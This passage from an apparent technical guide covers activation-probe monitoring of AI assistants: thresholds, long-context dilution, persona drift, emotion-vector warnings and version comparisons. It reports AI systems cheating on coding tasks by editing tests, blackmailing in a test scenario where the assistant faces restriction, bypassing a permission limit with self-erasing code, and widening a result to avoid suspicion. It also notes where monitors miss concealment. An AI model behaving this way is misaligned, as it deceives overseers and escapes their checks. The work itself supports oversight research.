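- Conversations of several turns, in which a harmful purpose emerged gradually or the discussion of security stayed harmless.
- Ordinary traffic from a different Google product than in training. They set the thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding and tested them on coding prompts.

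Each probe kept one threshold throughout.

| Method | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% | 63% |
| Attention-weighted mean over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 88% | 36% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.01% | 14% | 2% | 5% |
| Sum of 20 separate token maxima | 1.12% | 82% | 0% | 21% |
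| Attention-weighted mean in 10-token windows, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% | 14% |

Averaging dilutes the signal almost to nothing on prompts this long. If a 100-token request scores 20 points above the surrounding code, it raises the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by 0.002 points. An attention probe helps by learning to give some tokens more weight than others, but the request's share of the weight still shrinks as the prompt grows. If each token of the request gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request accounts for 95% of the total weight in a 5,000-token prompt but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt. The quantile scores that work on short passages have the same problem, because the top 1% of a 900,000-token prompt is 9,000 tokens and the request can supply at most 100 of them.

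Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but it produces more false alarms on longer prompts. If one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold, about 0.5% of 5,000-token prompts will contain such a token, as will 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Kramár and colleagues addressed this by averaging the scores in every window of 10 consecutive tokens and taking the highest average. With equal weights, a single token that scores 30 among zeros gives an average of 3, while 10 consecutive tokens that each score 8 give an average of 8. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also smooths token scores before taking the maximum in each chunk of text, and uses different thresholds for users' requests and the assistant's replies.

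An attention probe trained directly on long prompts worked about as well as the windows, flagging 1.2% of ordinary long prompts and missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. A separate, higher threshold for long prompts might also have made some of the maximum-based probes usable, since they missed almost no long attacks.

Some of these rates come from small samples, and the evidence about long prompts is much firmer than the evidence about multi-turn conversations. There were 812 ordinary long prompts, so the 1.2% is ten prompts and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.3%. The false-positive rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 conversations. The windowed probe flagged 11% of them, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 22%, and the moving average flagged 75%.

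The thresholds also reflect a judgment about how bad false alarms are relative to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. With the 50 to 1 ratio used in an earlier version, the windowed probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. A report of a monitor's performance should state these weights, because the same probe can have quite different error rates depending on them.

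### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A false-positive rate of 0.7% produces 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary prompts. Operators can reduce this number by using the probe to select prompts for a slower, more accurate second check. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their system ignored prompts below the lower one, flagged those above the upper one, and sent those in between to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars overlap and the thresholds for this comparison came from the test data, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

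The second check's false-positive rate on the cases it receives matters a lot. Suppose the probe's threshold is low enough to give 95% recall, with a 5% false-positive rate, and every flagged case goes to a larger model with 90% recall.

| | True cases | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 49,995 |
| Also flagged by the larger model, if it wrongly flags 1% | about 86 | 500 |
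| Also flagged by the larger model, if it wrongly flags 10% | about 86 | 5,000 |

A larger model that flags 1% of random harmless conversations may well flag 10% of the harmless ones that the probe wrongly forwards to it, because both may react to the same alarming words. The larger model's false-positive rate should therefore be measured on a sample of what the probe forwards. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining the two usually worked better than the probe alone, even with a language model that did worse than the probe, which is some evidence that they make different mistakes.

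Which cases count as uncertain depends on how common the concept is. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median score to the larger model. That made sense because half of their test cases were high-stakes, but they advise against using the rule in deployment. When one conversation in 10,000 is a true case, the median conversation is almost certainly harmless, and the cases worth sending on are those with scores near the top. In the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's score determines which exchanges go to a second classifier, and the final decision uses the average of both scores.

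Two-stage review does not solve deliberate evasion, which remains an open problem for probes and language-model classifiers alike.

### A checklist of shift tests

Before deployment, the operator should measure false positives and recall at a fixed threshold, separately for each kind of input the monitor will receive. Comparing matched versions of the same conversation helps isolate the cause of any difference in the results.

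| What changes | Test | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Put the same request into 500, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens of harmless text | A mean over tokens missed 99% of long attacks |
| Language | Translate harmless conversations and true cases | Two logs with different shares of English needed different thresholds |
| Format | Present the same content as prose, code, a list and a form with masked names | 28% of the filtered LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal details |
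| Topic | Sample harmless fiction, medical questions and security work | The word "emergency" triggered the high-stakes probe |
| Number of turns | Place the same request in the first and the twentieth turn | A moving average flagged 75% of harmless security conversations |
| Tool output | Sample ordinary results from every tool the assistant can use | False alarms rose when an injection probe moved to new applications |

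A monitor can have an acceptable overall false-alarm rate and still be useless for one group. If 98% of harmless conversations are in English and the monitor flags 0.5% of them, it could flag a quarter of the remaining 2% and still have an overall rate of about 1%. A sample of 1,000 harmless conversations per group is enough to notice a rise from 1% to 3%, since the expected number of false alarms goes from 10 to 30. Noticing a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes 10,000 per group. Operators who can't collect that many could test at a lower threshold, where false alarms are more common, and look for groups with unusually high rates.

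### Thresholds from old and new traffic

When a monitor moves to a new application, the operator can keep the old threshold or set a new one on that application's traffic. Kale and Vishwanath compared the two options for prompt-injection probes on six models. They chose each threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, using outputs from the training applications for the old threshold and from the new application for the new one. The table shows the range across models for false alarms and the median for the other measures. The number of second checks assumes that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack.

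| Probe | Source of the threshold | Normal outputs flagged | Second checks per million outputs | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Old applications | 2–11% | 60,000 | 80% |
| Standard | New application | 1–3% | 23,000 | 87% |
| Trained with matched negatives | Old applications | 1–7% | 37,000 | 82% |
| Trained with matched negatives | New application | 1–3% | 21,000 | 74% |

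With the new threshold, the standard probe raised fewer false alarms and caught more attacks. Both can improve because the results combine several applications, and the old threshold was probably too low for some and too high for others. The probe trained with matched negatives raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. Resetting a threshold therefore restores the false-positive rate more reliably than recall, which has to be measured again on labeled true cases.

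Kale and Vishwanath set the new thresholds on half of an application's user tasks and measured them on the other half. Even these thresholds flagged up to three times the intended 1%. In applications the probe had seen in training, one threshold set this way flagged 16%. The many tool outputs came from few distinct tasks, so they amount to a small sample.

The lack of labels on new traffic matters less at moderate thresholds. If one conversation in 10,000 is a true case, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic flags 100 in every 10,000, and on average at most one of those is a true case, so the operator can treat all of the traffic as harmless. This doesn't work at a target of 1 in 10,000, because the true cases could make up all of the flagged conversations and push the threshold too high. Someone then has to read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the true cases before setting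 the threshold.

A practical comparison of the old and new thresholds uses three recent samples of harmless traffic from different periods. The first is for setting the new threshold, the second for measuring how many conversations each threshold flags, and the third for repeating the check after a few weeks. A fixed set of labeled true cases shows what each threshold misses. The same check is needed when the model is updated, even if the traffic has not changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends testing a probe at its actual threshold after every update. Between these checks, an automatic test like the one in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) can warn that a classifier's inputs no longer resemble its calibration data. Such a warning is a reason to draw a new sample, since a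 change over months can come from the users as well as the model.

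## Following an assistant through a conversation

A threshold gives one result per conversation. Plotting the score turn by turn can also show when something changed, for example that an assistant's replies stopped resembling its usual ones after the eighth message. To interpret the plot, an operator needs a suitable baseline and needs to know whose state the score reflects.

### From token scores to a curve

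The usual method averages the scores of the tokens in each reply, leaving out the user's tokens and the template markers. This works for a property that runs through a whole reply, such as its tone, but the average can hide a single alarming sentence.

Suppose a conversation has the following scores on a direction for the assistant's usual character. The scores of similar harmless conversations have a standard deviation of 1 at every turn.

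| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average of similar harmless conversations | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Change since turn 1 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Difference from similar conversations | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

By turn 5, the conversation's score has fallen three standard deviations from its first turn, but it is only one standard deviation below the average for similar conversations at that turn. About one harmless conversation in six would score at least that low.

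Comparing a conversation with its own start is still useful because it removes stable differences between conversations, such as their language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that models' default scores on such a direction are higher in languages with plenty of available text. If all languages shared one baseline, the assistant would seem to have drifted in ordinary conversations in languages with less text.

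The average score can also fall when no conversation's score changes. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations stay at a score of 8 and end after turn 5, while the other 40 stay at a score of 5 and continue. The average drops from 6.8 to 5 at turn 6. Plotting only the conversations that reach the last turn avoids this.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction for how closely a model keeps to its default character. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded in four steps:

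1. They had each model play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. Five system prompts per character and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies for each.
2. They collected 1,200 default replies to the same questions, either without a system prompt or with one that told the model to answer as itself.
3. A judge model sorted the role-play replies by how fully they took on the character. Characters with fewer than ten suitable replies dropped out.
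4. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the reply tokens and subtracted the mean of the full role-play vectors from the mean of the default replies.

The result is a difference-in-means direction with many characters as the negatives. It lies close to the main axis along which the characters differ (a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer). That axis runs from figures like the ghost and the bard to the reviewer and the consultant, and the default assistant is almost at the consultant's end. A low score therefore means that a reply resembles the average of many characters, but it doesn't show which character the reply is closest to.

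Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI. They ran 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Another language model played the user, with one of five profiles and one of the 20 topics for that profile. The tested model had no system prompt.

The scores drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the assistant's usual range. They fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

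To find out what affects the score, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings (vectors that summarize a text's meaning) and used them to predict the score of the next reply. The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the score, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the score changed from the previous reply. Replies tended to score high after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and low after emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and pressure on the model to describe its inner experience.

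They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. The low figure for changes may look like a puzzle, but it is what one would expect if each score depended only on the latest message plus noise. Suppose the effects of successive messages have a correlation of ρ, and s² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of these effects. Then

R² for the score = 1 / (1 + s²)

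R² for the change = (1 − ρ)² / (2(1 − ρ) + 2s²)

An R² of 0.65 for the score implies that s² is 0.54. With that value, a correlation of 0.55 between successive messages gives an R² of 0.10 for the change. Nothing in this model accumulates over the conversation, so a falling curve could just mean that the user's messages have become more personal.

The model's earlier replies may still influence its later ones, because users respond to them. Much of the predictive power may also come from distinguishing coding messages from philosophical ones. A direct test would place the same user message after a coding history and after a therapy-like one, then compare the two replies.

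The study's main weakness is its use of simulated users. People checked every transcript for naturalness, and the agreement between three simulators is reassuring, but simulated users may also change over a conversation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) scored simulated users in 100 conversations along a direction for the user's role, and the scores fell as the conversations went on. Some of the assistant's apparent drift could therefore be a response to the simulated user's drift. The study also can't show how often drift happens with real people, or whether it happens in reasoning models, since none of the three models used reasoning.

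### What an alarm on the axis would mean

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a low score predicts harmful answers. They combined the 275 characters with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 openings and scored the first reply to each. They then continued every opening with each of 440 harmful questions and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

The first reply's score correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Each rate is an average over 440 answers, so the score must predict any single answer less well. Replies near the assistant's end of the axis rarely led to harmful answers. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

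The low scores in this test came from assigned roles. A model that reaches the same score after a long talk about grief may behave differently. Lu and colleagues give examples of harm after gradual drift. In one, Llama's score fell slowly as a simulated user grew attached to the model, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. But they looked for such conversations, so these examples don't show how often such harm occurs.

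Scores can also recover. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of insider information, and its score started low. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the score returned to its usual range. Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

An alarm based on the axis would therefore go off when a reply is unlike the model's default replies. The cause could be a dangerous persona, a poem the user asked for or a sensitive reply to someone in distress, so a second check makes more sense than an automatic refusal. A normal score does not show that a conversation is safe, because the experiment covered only harm connected with assigned characters.

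The study's own cutoff is unsuitable for an alarm. It belongs to a method called activation capping, which raises any activation with a score below τ until its score equals τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Capping with τ at the 25th percentile of scores from 912,000 earlier replies cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes the cap as acting only when activations leave the normal range. But this τ is roughly the average score of a default reply, so if default scores are symmetric, about half of ordinary replies fall below it. Capping those replies apparently does little damage, but an alarm set at the same level would flag all of them.

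### Drift in long coding sessions

Coding was one of the stable subjects in the simulated conversations, but Ding, Yu and colleagues found drift in coding conversations in *CONTEXTECHO* (2026), using 57 sessions that developers donated from their work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Some sessions ran to thousands of steps, where a step is one message from the user or the agent.

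The researchers copy a session at some point, ask an unrelated question in the copy, and then discard the copy so that the test never affects the session. One question asks for the model's favorite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model typically answers that it has no personal preferences, but after a long session it may say Python and give reasons. A judge model rates each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). As a control, the model answers the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the difference between the two ratings.

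In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organizations continued one session of 9,643 steps. The gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 of them. For the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. On factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested, so a long context did not make answers worse in general.

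The size of the effect is much less certain. Over all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was +0.165 according to the main judge, but averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. When Ding and colleagues combined two of the judges, they could not distinguish the gap from zero. The order of the models was more stable. In a later test, the gap was very large for Claude Opus 5 (+1.20) and almost zero for GPT-6 (+0.01).

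### Why the two studies disagree

The results don't fit the obvious explanation, session length. In a closer look at four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +0.68 after one step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same value by step 25. At this session's average of about eight steps per user turn, step 25 comes around the third turn, well within the 15 turns of the simulated conversations. The gap also didn't grow later in the sessions, and over the 57 sessions it declined slightly.

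The task could matter because a coding agent reads files and tool outputs that a coding chat lacks. Its details don't seem to matter, though, since shuffled text from a session, or text from an unrelated session, produced nearly the same gap as the real history.

Another difference is that in the simulated conversations each model continued from its own replies, whereas the 23 models continued a transcript that Claude had written. Some of the 23 may have picked up Claude's direct manner from the transcript.

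The most convincing explanation is that the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues scored replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself. Questions of that kind also moved the score in the simulated conversations. They can't explain the gap alone, because the control gets the same question, but a coding history may change how a model answers them without changing how it handles the next coding request. A coding assistant that names a favorite language has also hardly left its role. When Ding and colleagues asked the models directly about their identity, the answers were still almost fully assistant-like.

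Both studies included Qwen 3 32B, which allows a closer comparison. Ding and colleagues found a drift gap for this model in all 57 sessions. They also tried to undo the drop in its axis score after a coding session by adding the Assistant Axis to its activations at one layer. The axis score recovered, but the judge's rating fell by 0.24 points. They tried only three nonzero strengths and didn't check whether the text stayed fluent, so the fall may mean little. Still, the rating didn't recover with the axis score, which is a reason not to treat the score as a substitute for observing behavior.

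Neither study scored both kinds of reply on the axis at the same points in the same sessions. If only the answers to personal questions scored low, both results would be right.

### Whose emotion a score reflects

With emotion directions, it is also unclear whose emotion the curve shows. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that their vectors follow the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words, rather than a lasting state of the assistant.

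In their blackmail scenario, for example, the assistant reads a company's emails, including one in which an executive begs a colleague to keep an affair secret. The "desperate" score jumps on this email, which expresses the executive's desperation. It is high again later, when the assistant reasons about its own imminent restriction. A monitor that recorded only the highest score of the conversation wouldn't show which of these two moments produced it.

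A score can reflect an emotion that nobody in the text expresses. In the painkiller test, the user was cheerful about the dangerous dose, yet the "terrified" score rose on the user's words. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the rise as the model's assessment of the situation.

Their search for a direction that follows a speaker's emotion throughout a dialogue failed on natural text. They suggest that a lasting emotional state, if it exists, may not correspond to a direction. The model may instead look up earlier emotional passages when they become relevant. A score that returns to normal between two peaks therefore doesn't show that the assistant has calmed down, and several high scores in a row don't show a persistent mood.

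### Separating the speakers

The chat template marks whose turn each token belongs to, so an operator can draw a separate curve for each source of text.

| Tokens | What a high fear score may reflect |
|---|---|
| User's message | The user's fear, a character in the user's text, or a dangerous situation |
| Last marker before the reply | The tone of the coming reply |
| Assistant's reply | The reply's tone, a quotation, a fictional character, or a remark about the user's fear |
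| Tool output or pasted document | People or events in the document |

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the first two positions with eight messages to which the assistant should respond with a different emotion from the user's, such as an angry complaint about a useless answer. Emotion scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The scores at the colon predicted the scores in the reply better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The test was small and the replies were only 20 tokens long, but the results support treating the scores at the colon as a preview of the reply.

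They also built separate vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and for the emotion of the other party. The two kinds are nearly perpendicular. On the assistant's tokens, the other-party vectors give some information about the user, mixed with how the speaker might react to the user's emotion. Neither kind is specific to the assistant, since vectors built from dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" were very similar.

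Token position can't separate the assistant's emotions from those of a character in a story it is writing, because both appear in the assistant's tokens. The Assistant Axis has the same limitation, since requests for a particular voice lower its score. A second model can read the passage around each peak and record whether the emotion belongs to the assistant, the user, a character or nobody. After people have checked a sample of those judgments, operators could count only the assistant's peaks.

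### Emotion scores as an early warning

Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion vectors as live monitors. A strong "desperate" or "angry" score could trigger closer checks of the output, a human review or an attempt to calm the model's internal state. This is plausible because steering the model toward desperation increased cheating on programming tasks. But that result comes from a large artificial change, and a monitor has to work with the small changes that occur naturally.

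The blackmail scenario had six versions, each run 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" scores even before the reply began. The score at that point could help identify dangerous situations, but it can't predict which runs of a version will go wrong, because all 50 have the same text, and so the same score, until the reply starts.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested warnings within individual runs. They built a direction for "task badness" from the difference between stories about everyday tasks going badly and stories about them going well. None of the stories involved cheating. They then followed Qwen3.6-27B as it worked on programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing a test.

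In 48 runs with cheating, the score rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the typical activation length over the ten turns before the cheat. In 48 runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. No fixed threshold would have worked, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the score at which the others cheated. A monitor would have to measure the change within a run.

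Even 0.77 is too high an estimate for live use. To measure the rise, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared the last three turns before the cheat with those ten to twenty turns earlier, and measured the honest runs at the turn when cheating typically began. A live monitor would have to check for a rise at every turn, because the timing of a cheat isn't known in advance, and the extra checks would add false alarms.

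The score after the model cheats is just as important for monitoring. It fell to 0.8% by the end of the cheating runs, close to its level on solvable tasks, but stayed at 5.6% in the honest runs. An alarm based on the final score would therefore flag the honest failures and miss the cheating. A sudden fall after a long rise is also worth checking, since the model may have solved the task or found a way around it.

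The pattern also depends on the model. Gemma-4-31B showed a weaker rise on the same kind of task. On another task, where it could copy a competitor's work and the rules were unclear, its score separated cheating runs from the others only at the moment of cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, runs with cheating and runs with honest failures scored equally high, so a high score could show that the model was struggling but not whether it was cheating. An early warning based on the score therefore has to be tested on the deployed model and the kind of work that model does.

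### What emotion scores may miss

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that emotion scores may miss some of the most dangerous behavior, drawing on Anthropic's safety report (system card) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Peiris, "desperate" scores rose before the model cheated on tasks it was failing. But in a separate experiment on destructive actions, positive emotion vectors increased the behavior and negative ones reduced it. Monitoring based only on distress would therefore use the wrong signal for destructive actions.

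The system card also describes episodes of concealment. In one, the model got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In another, it deliberately widened a confidence interval to make its result look less suspicious. For these episodes, Anthropic reported features from sparse autoencoders, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but the card gives no emotion scores.

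Peiris offers two explanations. The model may have internal states that work like emotions and drive its behavior, or it may represent the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left or hiding a known violation. In the second case, emotion vectors would capture only the part of the situation that people usually describe in emotional terms. Having few options left sounds like desperation, but careful concealment may not correspond to any emotion.

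One of Peiris's arguments for the second explanation is weak. Steering a model toward desperation made it cheat without sounding desperate, and Peiris takes this as evidence that desperation wasn't the cause. But an internal state can affect a choice without changing the tone of the text, just as a desperate person can write a polite email.

The task-badness study offers some evidence on both sides. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their direction into a part made up of 53 emotion directions and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The emotional part distinguished runs with cheating from runs without it at an AUROC of 0.80, and the remainder at 0.75. With 48 runs in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, so information outside the emotion directions seems to be about as useful for a warning, which favors Peiris. In steering, however, subtracting the emotional part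 lowered cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting the remainder lowered it only to 70%, which suggests that the emotional part is more than a byproduct.

Peiris proposes computing emotion scores for the concealment episodes that Anthropic has already analyzed with other features. If the scores stay flat while the concealment features are active, emotion monitoring would miss this behavior, but if they change in a recognizable way, it might catch it. Two episodes are too few to estimate an error rate, so the same comparison would be needed on a larger set of concealment cases and on honest work under the same restrictions.

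## Separating a change in the model from a change in its users

The average score over all of an assistant's conversations can fall from one month to the next because users are asking for different things, the model has changed, or the direction no longer fits the model. The average alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### A fall from 1.70 to 1.28

Suppose an operator scores replies on a direction for the assistant's usual character. Coding conversations average 2.0 and emotional ones 0.5. In November, more people have emotional conversations, and the operator also releases a new version that scores lower on those conversations.

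| | Coding | Emotional talk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October's users, old version | 80% at 2.0 | 20% at 0.5 | 1.70 |
| November's users, old version | 60% at 2.0 | 40% at 0.5 | 1.40 |
| November's users, new version | 60% at 2.0 | 40% at 0.2 | 1.28 |

The change in users accounts for 0.30 of the total fall of 0.42, and the new version accounts for the other 0.12. The 0.12 is the 0.3 drop on emotional talk multiplied by emotional talk's 40% share in November. With October's users, the new version would have lowered the average by only 0.06, so anyone reporting its effect should state which month's users they assumed.

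The average can even move in the opposite direction from every group's score. If the new version had scored 2.1 on coding and 0.6 on emotional talk, both higher than before, the November average would still have fallen to 1.50.

Measures based on text have a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview analyzes conversations in which earlier Claude models expressed negative emotion. In 97% of them, the model had failed at a task and the user had criticized it. Harder tasks or more impatient users would therefore make a model look unhappier even if the model hadn't changed.

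Changes in the operator's instructions can also shift the scores. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, describes a test in which emotion probes on Claude Mythos 5 showed more joy and less sadness when a question began with a greeting from Anthropic's welfare team. A revised system prompt could similarly shift scores in every conversation at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model seemed slightly more likely than its predecessor to misstate the user's wishes to other agents, but cautions that Anthropic had also changed its instructions to those agents.

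The operator also needs to record which model wrote each reply and with what settings. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to older models for safety reasons. In one coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. In the same card, Anthropic corrects earlier results from the testing company Gray Swan, whose runs "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed.

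### Why raw scores from two versions can't be compared

The fall from 0.5 to 0.2 on emotional talk in the example could be an artifact of the measurement. Further training can make activations longer, shift them all by a constant or rotate the direction that represents a concept. All three change the dot product with the old direction, even if the model represents the concept as strongly as before. If the new version was trained from scratch, the old direction is meaningless in it, because the same position in the two models' activation vectors need not represent the same thing.

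A common reference set makes scores from the two model versions comparable. The operator runs both versions on the same texts, such as 1,000 factual questions, and uses the mean and standard deviation of each version's scores on those texts to convert its other scores to z-scores.

| | Reference mean, standard deviation | Coding: raw, standardized | Emotional talk: raw, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
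| Old version | 1.0, 0.5 | 2.0, +2.0 | 0.5, −1.0 |
| New version | 0.8, 0.6 | 2.0, +2.0 | 0.2, −1.0 |

With these reference values, the apparent change in the model disappears, because all scores are spread 20% more widely in the new version. If the reference mean and standard deviation had stayed at 1.0 and 0.5, the standardized score on emotional talk would have fallen to −1.6, and the change would need another explanation.

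Anthropic used a reference set to compare emotion vectors in Mythos Preview and earlier models. It asked each model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending, and recorded the activation just before the reply. It then subtracted the model's score on simple factual questions as a baseline. In most of the models, questions about the model scored about as high on the sadness vector as messages from distressed users, but in Mythos Preview they scored clearly lower.

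That gap could arise because Mythos Preview represented its own situation less negatively or because it represented users' distress more negatively. To distinguish these causes, Anthropic added a third set of prompts consisting of demanding tasks. In Mythos Preview, joy was about equal on these tasks and on the questions about the model itself, while in the other models it was notably higher on the tasks. This supports the view that the gap comes from the questions about the model itself.

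A reference set can't reveal a change that affects the reference texts as much as users' conversations. If a new version scored higher on sadness in every conversation, including those that ask factual questions, subtracting its score on factual questions would hide the increase. Using several reference sets helps only if at least one is unaffected, so the operator should also check whether the model's replies have changed.

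### Replaying the same conversations through both versions

The most informative comparison keeps the users' messages fixed and changes only the model:

1. Before the new version arrives, set aside several hundred conversations from each subject group, and a separate reference set.
2. Run both versions on them with the same system prompt, template and settings.
3. Rebuild the direction on the new version from the original positive and negative texts, and standardize each version's scores on the reference set.
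4. Repeat the top-passage search and the matched tests on the new version.
5. Compare the versions within each subject group, then weight the differences by the groups' shares in current traffic.

When one version is a further-trained copy of the other, the cosine between the old and rebuilt directions is a useful first check. In Scherbakov and colleagues' tests, directions built from separate batches of 128 stories per pole had a cosine of about 0.92 within a single model, so a similar value between versions would not be evidence of change if the rebuilt direction used new stories. If the rebuilt direction fails the matched tests, the operator should end the old series of scores rather than continue it under the same name.

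The replay can use the logged replies or let each version write its own. Doing both, and having each version process the other's replies, shows whether the writing or the internal response to it has changed. Here are two possible sets of standardized scores on emotional talk:

| Replies written by | Case 1: scored in old version | Case 1: scored in new version | Case 2: scored in old version | Case 2: scored in new version |
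|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| New version | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

In case 1, both versions score the new replies lower than the old ones, so the new version writes differently. In case 2, each version scores the old and new replies the same, but the new version's scores are lower. Either the new version represents the same text differently, or the rebuilt direction measures something slightly different. The matched tests are the best way to find out which.

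Replay also needs far fewer conversations than a comparison of two months, because most of the variation between conversations cancels out. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the two versions' scores on the same conversation are correlated at ρ = 0.9. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)) ≈ 0.45, and 500 replayed conversations estimate the average change as precisely as 5,000 separate conversations per version.

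However, a replay set can't show how the new version handles requests that users began making only after the set was frozen, so the operator should regularly add recent conversations and keep the old ones for continuity.

It also leaves out the model's influence on its users. A warmer assistant may attract more people who want to talk about their problems, in which case the new version caused part of the change in conversation subjects. Assigning users at random to the old or new version during the same weeks captures this effect. The subject labels should come from each user's opening message, since later messages respond to what the assistant wrote.

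### Tests for a shifted distribution

Once the scores are comparable, a statistical test can show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Three tests cover most needs:

- A test of means divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. A ratio above about 2 is significant at the 5% level.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each possible value in the two samples and takes the largest gap. It can detect a change in spread that leaves the mean alone. With n scores in each sample, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant.
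- A permutation test shuffles the month labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one. It works with any measure, including a median or a high percentile.

With very large samples, the first two tests detect differences too small to matter. Suppose October and November each have 1,000,000 conversations, scores have a standard deviation of 1, and every score is 0.01 higher in November. The difference is then seven standard errors, which would practically never happen by chance. Yet a random November conversation would score above a random October one only 50.3% of the time. With 1,000 conversations per month, the tests would be unlikely to detect the same rise.

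The same tests can miss an important change. Suppose 100 conversations a month normally score above the alarm threshold. In November, 200 others score five standard deviations above the average instead of near it.

| Change | Difference in means | Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap (significant above 0.0019) | Conversations above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.01 | 7 standard errors | 0.004 | 100 → about 104 |
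| 200 conversations jump to +5 | 0.7 standard errors | 0.0002 | 100 → 300 |

The 200 conversations are too few to move the mean or the overall shape of the distribution, but they are the ones a monitor is meant to find. The tail therefore needs its own test, which can be a count of conversations above a threshold fixed in advance. If nothing had changed, each month would have about 200 of the 400 high-scoring conversations, give or take 20, so a split of 100 to 300 is far outside the expected range.

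All of these calculations assume that conversations are independent, which is not true when some users contribute many of them. If each user contributes 20 conversations whose scores have a correlation of 0.2, a million conversations are only as informative as about 208,000 independent ones (1,000,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)). A permutation test can allow for this by moving all of a user's conversations together.

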